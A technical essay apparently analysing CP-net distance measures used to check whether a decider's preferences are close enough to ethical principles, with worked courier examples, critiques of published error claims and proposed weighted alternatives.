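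A program can compute O-CPD without building these rankings. In a dictionary order, the first feature on which two options differ decides which ranks higher. If a net has m features and f of them come after a given feature, a pair decided by that feature has the same values on the m − 1 − f earlier features, different values on the feature itself, and any values on the later ones. There are 2ᵐ⁻¹⁻ᶠ × 2ᶠ × 2ᶠ = 2ᵐ⁻¹⁺ᶠ such pairs. If the feature has r parents, its table has 2ʳ lines, and each line decides an equal share, 2ᵐ⁻¹⁺ᶠ⁻ʳ pairs. O-CPD is the sum of these counts over every line on which the two nets differ, divided by the total number of pairs.

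In the courier's nets, the first feature decides 16 pairs, the second 8 and the third 4. The medicines ordering conflicts with the courier's only on the hour, so the result depends on where the hour comes:

- last: 4/28 = 0.143
- second: 8/28 = 0.286
- first: 16/28 = 0.571

If the hour comes last in the order of features, the two rankings differ only by swaps of neighbouring options, such as fast-short-night and fast-short-day at the top. If the hour comes first, the courier's ranking puts all four night trips ahead of all four day trips, and the ethical ranking puts all four day trips first. The courier never said whether the hour matters more or less than the speed. Because the nets have no arrows, all six orders of the features are allowed, and whoever picks one makes that judgement for the courier. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that the distance depends on the order, and note that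 a conflict on the first feature always gives a distance of at least one half.

For parcels, O-CPD is 20/28, or 0.714, when speed is the first feature and hour is the last. Other feature orders give values from 0.429 to 0.857. Under any one order, the distance from the courier's ranking is greater for parcels than for medicines, because the conflict over the hour is part of both cases. But the distance for medicines under one order (0.571) can be greater than the distance for parcels under another (0.429), so distances from different feature orders are not comparable.

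O-CPD cannot be used if speed depends on route in one CP-net and route depends on speed in the other, because no single order of the variables puts each parent before its child in both nets.

### I-CPD, which counts flips

The second approximation, *induced CP-net distance* or I-CPD, needs no order of features. It uses only single worsening flips, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. Each line in the table of a feature with r parents ranks 2ᵐ⁻¹⁻ʳ such pairs, one for each way of setting the remaining non-parent features. The courier's three features have four pairs each, or 12 in all. The medicines ordering reverses four of them, so I-CPD is 4/12, or 0.333. The parcels ordering reverses eight, which gives 0.667. These are fairly close to the exact distances of 0.375 and 0.625, even though the method ignores all other pairs of trips.

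For nets with arrows, I-CPD takes some of those other pairs into account. A parent usually outranks its children, which is why fish soup with the wrong wine ranked above vegetable soup with the right one, so reversing the preference over soups would also reverse pairs in which the wine differs. If a feature has c children, I-CPD multiplies its count by 2ᶜ, so a line on which the nets differ adds 2ᵐ⁻¹⁻ʳ⁺ᶜ.

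Suppose the ethical ordering for medicines still favours fast driving by day but puts slow above fast at night. The ethical net then has an arrow from the hour to the speed. The courier's net has no such arrow, so we first split the courier's preference for speed into two identical lines, one for day and one for night. This gives both nets tables of the same shape and leaves the courier's ordering unchanged. The nets now differ on the line for the hour, which counts 8 because the hour has a child, and on the line for speed at night, which counts 2. The largest possible total is 8 for the hour, 4 for the two speed lines and 4 for the route, so I-CPD is 10/16, or 0.625.

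As printed, the formula for the largest possible total includes only one line per feature. It would give 14 here instead of 16, so a completely reversed net would be at a distance of 16/14, above the supposed maximum of 1. Presumably the sum should cover every line.

| Ethical ordering | Exact distance | I-CPD | O-CPD, lowest | O-CPD, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.571 |
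| Medicines, slow at night | 0.519 | 0.625 | 0.357 | 0.714 |
| Parcels | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.857 |

### Tests on random CP-nets

To test the approximations, Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from two to nine features. With nine features, computing the exact distance between two nets took about 33 seconds, roughly 1,200 times as long as the 27 milliseconds for either approximation. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of pairs of outcomes, 15 features would take about a day and a half. For very small nets, the exact method was faster than O-CPD because giving the tables the same shape also takes time.

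They then tested whether the approximations correctly identify which of two nets is closer to a third, the comparison that matters for a meta-ranking based on distance. O-CPD disagreed with the exact distance in about 9 per cent of cases and I-CPD in about 13 per cent, with little change as the nets grew. Guessing would be wrong about half the time. Both approximations also did better than two simple baselines that only record which table lines differ and give each the same weight.

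An ordering threshold depends on the size of the distance as well as on correct comparisons. The paper states in one place that the average error is never more than 10 per cent, and in another that the approximation is never more than 10 per cent away from the true distance. The second claim is false as a guarantee, because in the courier example O-CPD can give 0.143 where the exact distance is 0.375.

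The first claim depends on how one averages the errors. The formula subtracts the approximation from the exact distance, divides by the exact distance, and takes the mean without removing minus signs, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. For medicines, O-CPD is 62 per cent too low with the hour last and 52 per cent too high with the hour first, but the mean of these two errors is less than 5 per cent. The chart for O-legal nets also has an axis that runs to 25 per cent, which suggests that some averages may exceed 10 per cent. For nets without a common feature order, the paper's average error for I-CPD is around 7 per cent. An online catalogue of voting experiments describes this experiment by Loreggia and colleagues as "not entirely clear to analyze".

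*CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same four authors, provides a better check because it reports absolute errors, which cannot cancel out. I-CPD differed from the exact distance by an average of 0.058 for nets with three features, falling to 0.037 for nets with seven. The average distance between random nets is 0.5, because reversing every preference in one of two nets turns a distance d into 1 − d. The average error is therefore about 7 to 12 per cent of the average distance, so the original claim was close to correct for I-CPD.

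### Why real preferences may be harder

All these tests used random nets, for lack of real data. Random nets look very different from the courier's. Of the 481,776 CP-nets with four two-valued features, only 16 have no arrows, so a uniform random sample will almost never include one. But simple, unconditional preferences are probably common among people, and short lists of ethical principles may often be unconditional as well.

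Nets without arrows are also the hardest case for the approximations. Both go wrong only because of pairs that at least one ordering leaves unranked, and Loreggia and colleagues argue that nets without arrows have the most of these. The proportion grows quickly, from 32 per cent of all pairs with three features to 85 per cent with nine. Suppose a decider and an ethical ordering, both without arrows, conflict on exactly one feature and agree on all the rest:

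| Measure | 3 features | 9 features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | 0.375 | 0.258 |
| I-CPD | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| O-CPD, conflict on the last feature | 0.143 | 0.002 |
| O-CPD, conflict on the first feature | 0.571 | 0.501 |

With nine features, I-CPD is less than half the exact distance. I-CPD is the share of features in conflict, so it keeps shrinking as one adds features everyone agrees on. The exact distance never falls below 0.25, because in a large net only one ordering ranks roughly half of the pairs that either ranks, and each of these adds 0.5. It is debatable whether a single disagreement among many features should count for that much, and a smaller number may be closer to what people mean by a small disagreement. But I-CPD is then a different measure with its own merits, and no longer a good approximation of the Kendall tau distance.

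### CPMetric, a learned distance

CPMetric replaces the formulas with a neural network that learns from examples to predict the exact distance. It receives each CP-net as two tables of numbers. The first is a normalised Laplacian matrix, which encodes the arrows between the features. The second lists each feature's preferred value for every combination of the other features' values.

The network is *siamese*, meaning it has two identical halves, each of which compresses one CP-net into a short list of numbers. Further layers combine the two lists and estimate the distance, either as a number or as one of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1. In some versions the researchers first trained the halves separately as *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input and try to reconstruct it, so that the halves started with a useful way of summarising a CP-net.

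They trained a network for each size from three to seven features. For each size they generated 1,000 random nets and set aside 100 for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits. The training examples were pairs of the other 900, together with their exact distances. These are the results for the version whose autoencoder compresses both tables together:

| Features | Average error, CPMetric | Average error, I-CPD | Correct-interval score (F-score) |
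|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.69 |

The F-score combines how often the network is right when it picks an interval with how many members of that interval it finds. Random guessing would score about 0.19. At seven features, the three versions of the network score between 0.65 and 0.69, so the text's claim of accuracy above 70 per cent for all sizes is not quite true. One version is also slightly worse than I-CPD at picking the interval at that size. CPMetric predicts the number itself more accurately than I-CPD at every size, though its lead shrinks from 0.028 at four features to 0.012 at seven. It is also faster. At seven features, it takes about 0.14 milliseconds to decide which of two nets is closer to a third, while I-CPD takes 4.65.

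These gains are of limited use to the compromise procedure, where a few milliseconds hardly matter. Training the network requires exact distances for a great many pairs, the slow computation it is meant to avoid. The second input table also doubles in width with each added feature, and at 30 features it would have some 16 billion entries. In the CPMetric paper, Loreggia and colleagues leave to future work using what a network learns on small nets to help train one for larger nets, whereas I-CPD works at any size without training.

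Small distances are also a difficulty because most pairs of random nets are about 0.5 apart and very close pairs are rare. When the researchers sampled the data so that all distances were about equally common, the average error roughly doubled for nets with three and four features. Someone who sets a strict ordering threshold needs accurate estimates for very close pairs, but CPMetric was trained on the fewest examples of these.

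The two papers also describe the scaling differently. The first divides by the number of pairs that at least one ordering ranks. The CPMetric paper divides by the number of options, which would put the courier and the medicines at a distance of 9/8, greater than 1. Perhaps the authors meant the number of all pairs, which would give 9/28, or 0.321. But they also assume that every CP-net has one opposite at a distance of exactly 1, which only fits the first paper's scaling, so the network probably learned that scaling. A threshold of 0.35 would accept the courier's first choice at 0.321 but reject it at 0.375, its distance under the first paper's scaling. Anyone applying one paper's threshold to another's distances should therefore check that both use the same scaling.

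### Earlier and later measures

Wicker (2006), in *Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets*, attempted a practical-to-compute distance between CP-nets before Loreggia and colleagues, who believed their attempt was the first. He wanted to help users of social networks find people with similar tastes, and compared the orderings that their CP-nets induce. He built on a distance that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proposed in 1962 and Kenneth Bogart later extended to incomplete orderings. It counts the comparisons that appear in one ordering but not the other. A reversed pair counts twice, once for each direction, and a pair that only one ordering ranks counts once, so the distance is twice the unscaled Kendall tau distance with p = 0.5.

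It is also just as slow, so Wicker and Doyle (2008), in *Comparing Preferences Expressed by CP-networks*, looked for a faster measure that would still agree with it about which of two nets is closer to a third. They rejected the simplest candidate, counting the edits needed to turn one net into the other, because its comparisons disagree with those based on the orderings themselves. Their *table expansion metric* compares the two nets' preferences over each feature under every combination of the other features, and they show how to compute it from the original tables without writing out every combination.

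For nets without arrows, Wicker and Doyle's measure, divided by its largest possible value, gives the same results as I-CPD (0.333 for medicines and 0.667 for parcels). Unlike I-CPD, it gives no extra weight to features with children. When the ethical ordering favours slow driving at night, it comes to 0.5, closer to the exact value of 0.519 than I-CPD's 0.625. One example cannot show which measure is better in general, but the older one would be worth including in any future test.

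*A CP-Net based Qualitative Composition Approach for an IaaS Provider* (2021) uses a similar count to help a cloud computing company choose a set of customers whose combined preferences match its own. It measures similarity as the share of single-feature comparisons that two nets have in common, or compares their tables directly if both nets have the same arrows.

Alkhiri and Mouhoub (2022), in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, combine CP-nets with hard constraints, which could represent ethical prohibitions. They propose two measures, both for nets with the same arrows and the same constraints. The first finds the best available options in each net and averages the number of features on which they differ. The second is the share of single-feature comparisons that the nets have in common. It is called a distance, but it equals 1 for identical nets and 0 for opposite ones. The worked example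 calculates it incorrectly. Two people agree on 10 of 12 comparisons, which should give 0.83 by the definition, but the calculation uses the two on which they differ and gives 0.17. The experiments, again on random data, measure only speed. No newer measure for CP-nets seems to have appeared since, including in 2025 and 2026.

The second measure also counts comparisons between options that the constraints have ruled out. Suppose the law forbids driving fast with parcels on board. Only the four slow trips remain, and for these the courier's ordering differs from the ethical one only on the hour. The Kendall tau distance between the two orderings falls from 0.625 to 0.5 when it is computed over only the available trips. Alkhiri and Mouhoub's measure stays at 0.33 because it still includes the disagreement about speed, even though the courier can no longer choose to drive fast.

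## The first test: when the decider's first choice is accepted

If the distance between the two orderings is within the ordering threshold, the decider takes their first choice, however unethical it is. Rossi and Mattei require only that the preferences be "close enough" to the ethical principles, and they recommend no value for the limit. cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, a set of student notes on a 2021 lecture by Loreggia, calls the limit t1 and describes it as the acceptable degree of disagreement between the two CP-nets.

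Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the courier is carrying medicines. The courier's favourite trip is fast-short-night, while the ethical optimum is the same trip by day.

| Measure | Distance | First choice accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| O-CPD, hour last | 0.143 | yes |
| O-CPD, hour second | 0.286 | no |
| I-CPD | 0.333 | no |
| Exact distance | 0.375 | no |
| O-CPD, hour first | 0.571 | no |

The courier's preferences and the ethical principles are the same in every row, but whether the courier may drive at night without further checks depends on a technical choice unrelated to either.

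A threshold therefore has meaning only for a particular distance measure. When neither net has arrows, even one conflict puts the exact distance above 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 then accepts only deciders who agree with the principles on every feature, and whose first choice is already the ethical optimum. Under I-CPD, the same threshold allows two conflicts in ten features. O-CPD can allow far more, as the next examples show.

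### Close rankings with different first choices

Suppose a decider and a set of principles rank 100 options identically, except that the decider's favourite is the ethically worst. In a complete ranking of n options, moving the top option to the bottom reverses only its n − 1 pairs with the others. Dividing by the total of n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives a distance of 2/n. This is 0.25 for 8 options but only 0.02 for 100, so a threshold of 0.2 would allow this decider to choose the ethically worst option.

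We can call it a *false acceptance* when the orderings are close enough to pass the first test but the first choice lies outside the option threshold. A single misplaced first choice adds less to the distance when the list of options is longer.

The extreme case cannot occur with CP-nets, at least under O-CPD. The first feature in the shared order has no parents, so each net has only one preference about it. If the decider's favourite is the ethically worst option, the nets must disagree about that feature, and that disagreement alone makes O-CPD at least one half.

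Milder false acceptances are still possible. Reversing an unconditional preference over the last feature adds only 1/(2ᵐ − 1) to O-CPD, where m is the number of features. This is 0.143 with three features, as in the courier example, and about 0.001 with ten. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, mentions a driver who may want to go as fast as possible and run over certain small animals. Suppose the drive has ten features, and this driver agrees with the ethical ordering on nine but would rather not brake for animals. If braking for animals comes last in the order of features, the driver's first choice will be accepted at almost any threshold.

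Several conflicts on late features also produce only a small O-CPD. If the two nets have opposite unconditional preferences on the last q features and agree on the rest, O-CPD is (2^q − 1)/(2ᵐ − 1). For seven conflicts among ten features, that is 127/1,023, or 0.124. The driver would pass the test with a favourite that has the ethically wrong value on seven of the ten features. This favourite comes 128th out of 1,024 in the complete ethical ranking that O-CPD uses.

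These small distances are arguably correct if animals really matter least, because a dictionary order treats the last feature as the least important. The designer can put the ethically weightiest features first, but only if parents still come before the features that depend on them. For example, if the principle about braking for animals depends on the speed, because braking hard at high speed is dangerous, then speed must come first even if the animals matter more.

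In the CPMetric paper, Loreggia and colleagues argue that two nets should be compared by the distance between the whole orderings they induce, and that surface differences such as a single statement are unimportant. This is reasonable for finding people with similar tastes, but it suits the first test poorly, because the decider will act on only one option and a single statement can determine which option comes first.

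### False alarms

The opposite error is a *false alarm*, in which a decider fails the first test even though their first choice is ethically acceptable. Suppose the decider's complete ranking and the one based on the principles have the same option at the top but rank all the others in opposite orders. Only the n − 1 pairs that contain the top option keep their order, so the distance is (n − 2)/n. That is 0.75 for 8 options and 0.98 for 100, large enough for the decider to fail badly.

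This does no harm and only adds a little computation. The second test starts with the decider's top-ranked option, which is the ethical optimum itself, and accepts it immediately because its distance is zero.

With CP-nets, the test can wrongly reject the ethical optimum only if at least one net has arrows, because two nets without arrows that have the same best option are identical. With arrows, two three-feature nets that share a best option can be up to 0.25 apart under O-CPD, which is enough to fail a threshold of 0.2.

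The example of the courier with medicines shows a milder false alarm. Under the exact distance, fast-short-night scores 0.375 and fails the first test. But it differs from the ethical optimum only in the hour, so the second test accepts it immediately if the option threshold allows one differing feature.

### What the first test changes

Since the second test corrects every false alarm, we can ask what would happen if the first test were dropped and every decider went straight to the second. There are four cases:

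| | First choice within the option threshold | First choice outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Orderings close** | first choice, with or without the first test | first choice with the first test, compromise option without it |
| **Orderings far apart** | first choice, with or without the first test | compromise option, with or without the first test |

Dropping the first test changes the outcome only in the top-right case, where it replaces an option outside the option threshold with one inside it. The first test therefore affects the outcome only by exempting some deciders from the option threshold because their orderings are close to the ethical one overall.

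For the courier with medicines, the exemption matters only if the option threshold is so strict that it allows only the ethical optimum. It matters more for the courier with parcels. Suppose the ordering threshold is 0.5 and the features are ordered route, speed, hour. O-CPD is then 0.429, which is below the threshold, so the courier may drive fast at night, although both the speed and the hour are ethically wrong. Without the first test, an option threshold of one feature would make the courier give up either driving fast or driving at night.

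This exemption does not fit the procedure's stated purpose very well. Rossi and Mattei want the ethical boundary to take effect when a person's preferences suggest actions that are too unethical. That condition applies to actions, and the action in the top-right case is too unethical by the procedure's own standard for single options. The exemption is even harder to reconcile with the claim in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* that principles should override preferences when the two conflict.

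### Should some deciders be exempt?

One reason for an exemption is to give more latitude to deciders who agree with the principles about nearly everything, but that agreement seems a weak excuse for picking the worst option. Most people think that morality leaves some room for doing what one likes, and such a decider may seem to have earned more of it. However, the option threshold already gives every decider some latitude, and a designer who finds it too strict can raise it for everyone. The first test adds latitude with no upper limit, based on how the decider ranks options that he or she isn't going to choose. A decider who puts 99 other options in the right order can therefore pick the worst one.

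A better version of this argument starts from the possibility that the ethical ordering is wrong. People write these orderings by hand or fit them to survey answers, and either method can produce mistakes. If the decider agrees with an ordering almost everywhere, a single disagreement is some evidence of a mistake there. But it is at least as likely that the decider wants something they shouldn't have. The sensible response would be to have someone review the disagreement, whereas the first test accepts the choice without telling anyone.

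The value of latitude also depends on what deciders lose without it. A second abstract under the title *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports an experiment in which following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as measured by the decider's own preferences. The abstract gives no figures, and the result may not carry over to real people. If it does, the case for the exemption is weaker, because the deciders exempted by the first test would have lost little by going through the second.

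The other reason for the first test, that it might save checking, doesn't hold for a single decision, because the test takes more work than the check it would replace. Finding the ethical optimum takes one forward sweep, and comparing the first choice with it means counting the features on which they differ. Measuring the distance between the orderings requires going through every line of both sets of tables, even with the fast approximations, and the exact distance takes far longer.

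The saving could be real when the same decider makes many choices from the same two orderings. A decider at a Kendall tau distance of 0.02 would choose wrongly between two random options about twice in every hundred tries. If the courier had a different pair of trips to choose from each day, a small distance would be a good reason to supervise the courier less closely.

Rossi and Loreggia describe a similar division of labour, based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. They write that in people, the slow system monitors the ethical behaviour of the fast one, which would otherwise act only on intuition and subjective preferences. They ask whether machines should be built the same way. A designer who built such a machine could use the distance between the orderings to decide how often the slow system needs to check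 the fast one.

A decider who can have their favourite will choose it every time. If the only mistake in their ranking is at the top, they will go wrong on nearly every occasion. The distance implies a 2 per cent error rate only for choices between random pairs, which are rare in practice. Less supervision is safe only if the mistakes are spread evenly through the ranking or the favourite is seldom available.

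Someone who knows how the first test works can also exploit the exemption by lying about their preferences. They can put the option they want at the top of their stated ranking and copy the ethical ordering for everything else. With 100 options, the distance between that ranking and the ethical ordering is at most 0.02. Without the first test, lying can still affect which compromise option comes first, but it can't secure an option outside the option threshold.

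These considerations favour dropping the first test for single decisions, certainly where a bad choice could do serious harm. A designer who wants to keep it should at least make the distance more sensitive to what the decider would choose.

### Giving more weight to the top of the ranking

The Kendall tau distance counts a reversal between the two best options exactly as much as one between the two worst. A *top-weighted* distance counts reversals near the top more heavily. In one simple version, a pair of options at positions i and j in the decider's ranking has a weight of 1/(i × j). The distance is the total weight of the reversed pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs:

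weighted distance = (sum of 1/(i × j) over reversed pairs) / (sum of 1/(i × j) over all pairs)

For the courier with medicines and the hour last, the ethical ranking swaps positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The weights of these pairs are 1/2, 1/12, 1/30 and 1/56, which add up to 0.635. Dividing this by 2.930, the total weight of all 28 pairs, gives a distance of 0.217. The swap of positions 1 and 2 accounts for more than three quarters of that distance.

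| Difference between the two rankings | Unweighted | Top-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Courier and medicines, hour last | 0.143 | 0.217 |
| Favourite is ethically worst, 8 options | 0.250 | 0.586 |
| Favourite is ethically worst, 100 options | 0.020 | 0.331 |
| Same favourite, all else reversed, 8 options | 0.750 | 0.414 |

The weighting reduces both kinds of error by raising the distance when the favourite is ethically bad and lowering it when the two sides agree on the favourite. The courier now narrowly fails the threshold of 0.2, but this means little because a new measure would need a new threshold.

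Weighting barely changes the distance for the driver who would rather not brake for animals. With ten features and animals last, it rises from 0.001 to 0.025, because the dictionary order still makes the driver's favourite the second most ethical of 1,024 options. The formula also needs the position of every option, so it works only on complete rankings and loses the speed that O-CPD gains by working from the tables. This is no great problem for 1,024 options, but it would be for the billion that thirty features produce.

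### Testing the option instead of the ordering

A more direct repair is to compare the decider's first choice with the ethical optimum and ignore the rest of the two rankings. The second test already does this with the first option it reaches, so the repair amounts to dropping the first test. It would stop the driver whose favourite is wrong on seven features out of ten, unless the option threshold were extremely loose. Counting features would not stop the driver who is wrong only about the animals if the threshold allows one difference. Stopping that driver requires a distance between options that weights features by importance, or a hard constraint against running animals over.

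A designer who still wants to reward overall agreement between the two orderings could raise the option threshold when they are close, for example from one differing feature to two, instead of removing it. The courier with parcels, who passed the first test at 0.429, could then still drive fast at night, because that trip differs from the ethical optimum on two features. The driver with seven wrong features could not go ahead, however close the orderings were.

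## The second test: moving down the ranking to a compromise

A decider who fails the first test may have to give up the option at the top of their ranking. The search for a replacement has five steps:

1. Linearise the preference ordering, so that it ranks every pair of options.
2. Find the ethical optimum with a forward sweep.
3. Take the highest option in the decider's ranking that the search has not yet tried.
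4. Measure its distance from the ethical optimum.
5. If that distance is within the option threshold, choose the option and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

For step 1, Loreggia and colleagues give a short recursive algorithm that produces the same dictionary order as O-CPD. The algorithm outputs the options from the top down, so a program can test each one as it appears without first listing the whole ranking.

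The search always ends if the ethical optimum is available. Its distance from itself is zero, so the search stops there if it has not stopped earlier.

Rossi and Mattei describe the option threshold as a limit on "distances between decisions of the two CP-nets" but do not specify how to measure such a distance. The examples below use the simplest reading, the *Hamming distance*, which is the number of features on which the decider's option differs from the ethical optimum.

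A later paper by Loreggia and colleagues, *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, gives this assumption some support. It represents a course of action as a third CP-net to judge whether it is closer to the user's preferences or to the ethical principles. The obvious way to turn an option into a CP-net is to prefer each of its values unconditionally. If the ethical net has no arrows either, the I-CPD between the two is the number of differing features (the Hamming distance) divided by the total number of features.

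### The courier with parcels

With parcels on board, the ethical optimum is slow-short-day. Suppose the courier's features come in the order speed, route, hour. The search then works down this list:

| Place in the courier's ranking | Option | Features that differ from the ethical optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast, short, night | 2 |
| 2 | fast, short, day | 1 |
| 3 | fast, long, night | 3 |
| 4 | fast, long, day | 2 |
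| 5 | slow, short, night | 1 |
| 6 | slow, short, day | 0 |
| 7 | slow, long, night | 2 |
| 8 | slow, long, day | 1 |

With an option threshold of 0, the search accepts only the ethical optimum, so it stops at the sixth trip. With a threshold of 1, it stops at the second trip, fast-short-day, so the courier may still drive fast, but only by day.

With a threshold of 2, the search stops immediately at fast-short-night, the first choice that the courier had just lost by failing the first test. The same happens whenever the option threshold is at least the number of features on which the first choice differs from the ethical optimum. The decider then gets their first choice whether or not they pass the first test, so the ethical principles have no effect on the outcome. For this courier, the principles can affect the outcome only if the threshold is 0 or 1.

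Unlike in the first test, a decider also can't gain by lying in the search. Their stated ranking has no effect on which options are acceptable, so reporting a complete ranking honestly gets them their favourite acceptable option. On its own, the second test works like a hard constraint that forbids every option beyond a certain distance and leaves the choice among the rest to preference.

### Which feature gives way

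The courier's ordering does not determine whether the speed or the hour matters more. If the features come in the order hour, speed, route, the ranking starts with fast-short-night, fast-long-night and slow-short-night. A threshold of 1 rules out the first two and allows the third. The courier now drives at night, but slowly, although neither the preferences nor the ethical principles have changed.

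Three of the six feature orders put the speed before the hour and lead to fast-short-day, and the other three lead to slow-short-night. Of all 48 linearisations of the courier's ordering, including those that don't follow a dictionary order, 24 lead to each compromise.

For dictionary orders, we can predict the result without going down the list. We start with an allowance equal to the option threshold and go through the features in order, giving each one the value that the decider prefers, given the values already set. Each time that value differs from the one in the ethical optimum, we subtract one from the allowance. Once the allowance reaches zero, we give every remaining feature its value in the ethical optimum.

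With the order speed, route, hour and a threshold of 1, this gives fast (which uses up the allowance), then short, then day. The shortcut works because the decider can always match the ethical optimum on all later features, which adds nothing to the distance. The decider can therefore keep a preferred value exactly when enough of the allowance remains. With 30 two-valued features, a single conflict on the first feature and a threshold of 0, the shortcut takes 30 steps, while the original search would reject more than 500 million options before reaching an acceptable one.

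It also shows that the search lets deciders get their way on the conflicts that come first in their own order of features and has them give way on those that come last, regardless of how serious each conflict is. Suppose the short route passes a school, so that driving fast is dangerous, while driving at night only disturbs the neighbours' sleep. With speed first and a threshold of 1, the courier makes the smaller concession, driving by day but still going fast past the school.

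Conceding whatever the decider cares about least is a reasonable way to limit the decider's loss, but a less reasonable way to make the choice more ethical. Rossi and Loreggia describe the procedure almost the other way round, as finding a decision that complies with the principles and is close enough to the individual's preference. Taken literally, this suggests going down the ethical ranking until an option is close enough to the decider's first choice. If the ethical ranking puts speed first, then route, then hour, the search passes over slow-short-day, which differs from the courier's favourite on two features, and stops at slow-short-night. This compromise concedes the hour, the feature that matters least in the ethical ranking, and keeps the van slow.

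Ethical principles can also influence the courier's ranking by accident. Suppose the ethical net has an arrow from the hour to the speed because slow driving is ethically better only by day, when more people are in the street. The ethical optimum is still slow-short-day. O-CPD needs one feature order for both nets, so the hour must come before the speed. If the designer uses the same order for the second test, with a threshold of 1, the courier gives up fast driving to keep the night, even if speed matters more to them. The second test needs only the optimum from the ethical net, so it doesn't require a shared order, and the designer can let the decider order the features in any way their own arrows allow.

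It may be better not to linearise, and instead have the program collect every acceptable option that no other acceptable option beats in the decider's original ordering. For the courier with parcels and a threshold of 1, these are fast-short-day and slow-short-night. The program could then let the courier choose, or pick the option with the less serious ethical fault. If neither net has arrows and the two nets conflict on k features, a threshold of t leaves k!/(t!(k − t)!) such options. That is two for the courier and ten for five conflicts with a threshold of 2, but ten conflicts with a threshold of 5 leave 252, more than most people would want to read through.

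### How much the decider gives up

One abstract of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports the experiment mentioned above, in which the quality of decisions did not "significantly degrade", but it does not describe the design or the thresholds. The experiment may appear in a paper with the same title and authors, which dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists under a 2018 symposium series. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* repeats the claim about quality without adding figures. It is unclear whether "significantly" means that the loss was small or that a statistical test failed to detect one.

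Some arithmetic suggests the claim is plausible, at least by one measure of quality. Suppose the decider's preferred value for each feature is as likely to conflict with the ethical optimum as to match it, as one would expect from random CP-nets. Let L(t) be the compromise option's average distance from the top of the ranking, as a fraction of a very long list, when the option threshold is t. With a threshold of 0, the decider must take the ethical optimum, which on average lies halfway down, so L(0) = 1/2.

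With a higher threshold, the decider always keeps the preferred value of the first feature and stays in the top half of the ranking. Half the time this uses up one unit of the allowance, and half the time it doesn't. The same problem then repeats itself within the top half:

L(t) = ½ × [½ L(t) + ½ L(t − 1)]

Solving this gives L(t) = L(t − 1)/3, so each extra unit of threshold cuts the average fall to a third. For ten features and 1,024 options, the exact averages are close to this:

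| Option threshold | Places the decider falls | Share of the ranking | Features on which the decider gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 170 | 17% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 56 | 5.5% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.8% | 2.1 |

These averages assume that every decider takes the second test. Those who pass the first test keep their favourite, so the average loss under the full procedure would be smaller.

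With a threshold of 2, the typical decider makes a more ethical choice that is still in the top 6 per cent of their own ranking, but they give up their preferred value on three of the ten features. The fall in rank looks small because a dictionary order gives late features almost no weight, and the search changes only those features. Losing three preferred values would be a considerable loss for someone who cares about the ten features more or less equally.

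The ethical content of the principles does not affect this calculation, so an optimum picked by tossing a coin for each feature would give the same averages. A small loss of preference quality is therefore evidence that the search protects the decider's main preferences, but not that ethics and preferences are easy to reconcile. It also doesn't measure how much more ethical the decisions became. A useful experiment would report both the loss of preference quality and the ethical gain for a range of thresholds, preferably with preferences collected from real people.

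### Giving serious faults more weight

The Hamming distance counts every differing feature once, regardless of its importance. It also ignores the size of a difference. If the speed could be 30, 50 or 90 kilometres an hour and the ethical optimum were 30, then 50 and 90 would both be one feature away.

The result even depends on how the designer divides an option into features. Suppose we split the courier's speed into two features, one for main roads and one for side streets, and the ethical ordering favours slow driving on both. Driving fast everywhere by day now differs from the optimum on two features, so a threshold of 1 no longer allows it. The courier has to slow down on the side streets, even though only the description of the trip has changed.

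A *weighted* Hamming distance adds a weight for each differing feature instead of adding one. The penalties used earlier for the parcels can serve as weights, with 5 for driving fast, 4 for driving at night and 2 for the long route. The table compares the courier's favourite and the two possible compromises under three measures. The third measure is the option's place in the ethical ranking for parcels, with the features in the order speed, route, hour.

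| Option | Hamming distance | Weighted distance | Place in the ethical ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, short, night | 2 | 9 | 6th |
| fast, short, day | 1 | 5 | 5th |
| slow, short, night | 1 | 4 | 2nd |

The two compromises have the same Hamming distance, but the other two measures distinguish them. With a limit of 4 on the weighted distance, the search gives slow-short-night under all six feature orders. Fast driving has a weight of 5, which exceeds the limit, so the courier's order of features no longer affects which conflict the search resolves.

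Any feature whose weight exceeds the limit also works as a hard constraint. A large enough weight on braking would therefore prevent a driver who would rather not brake for animals from acting on that preference. Smaller faults still allow compromise, so the weighted distance is a fairly natural way to combine prohibitions with a ranking.

The distance could instead be the largest weight among the differing features, in the spirit of the fuzzy constraints that Loreggia and colleagues discuss. With a limit of 4, slow-long-night is then acceptable because its worst fault weighs 4, whereas its weighted sum of 6 exceeds the limit. The drawback is that any number of small faults count for no more than one, so a driver with nine minor violations would be as close to the optimum as a driver with one minor violation.

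Somebody has to choose the numbers in both versions. The limit of 4 rules out fast driving only because its weight is 5, and the difference between 4 and 5 is a moral judgement about speeding and noise. Giving every feature a weight of 1, as the unweighted count does, is also a moral judgement, and in most cases probably a worse one.

### Distances between cases and between strategies

Other researchers in ethics have used distance to compare situations with each other, rather than an option with an ideal. In *The value alignment problem* (2019), the philosopher Martin Peterson represents choice situations as points in a space, with morally similar ones close together. Each moral principle has a paradigm case, a situation to which it clearly applies. A new situation falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest. This divides the space into one region per principle, and nobody has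 to specify a utility function beforehand.

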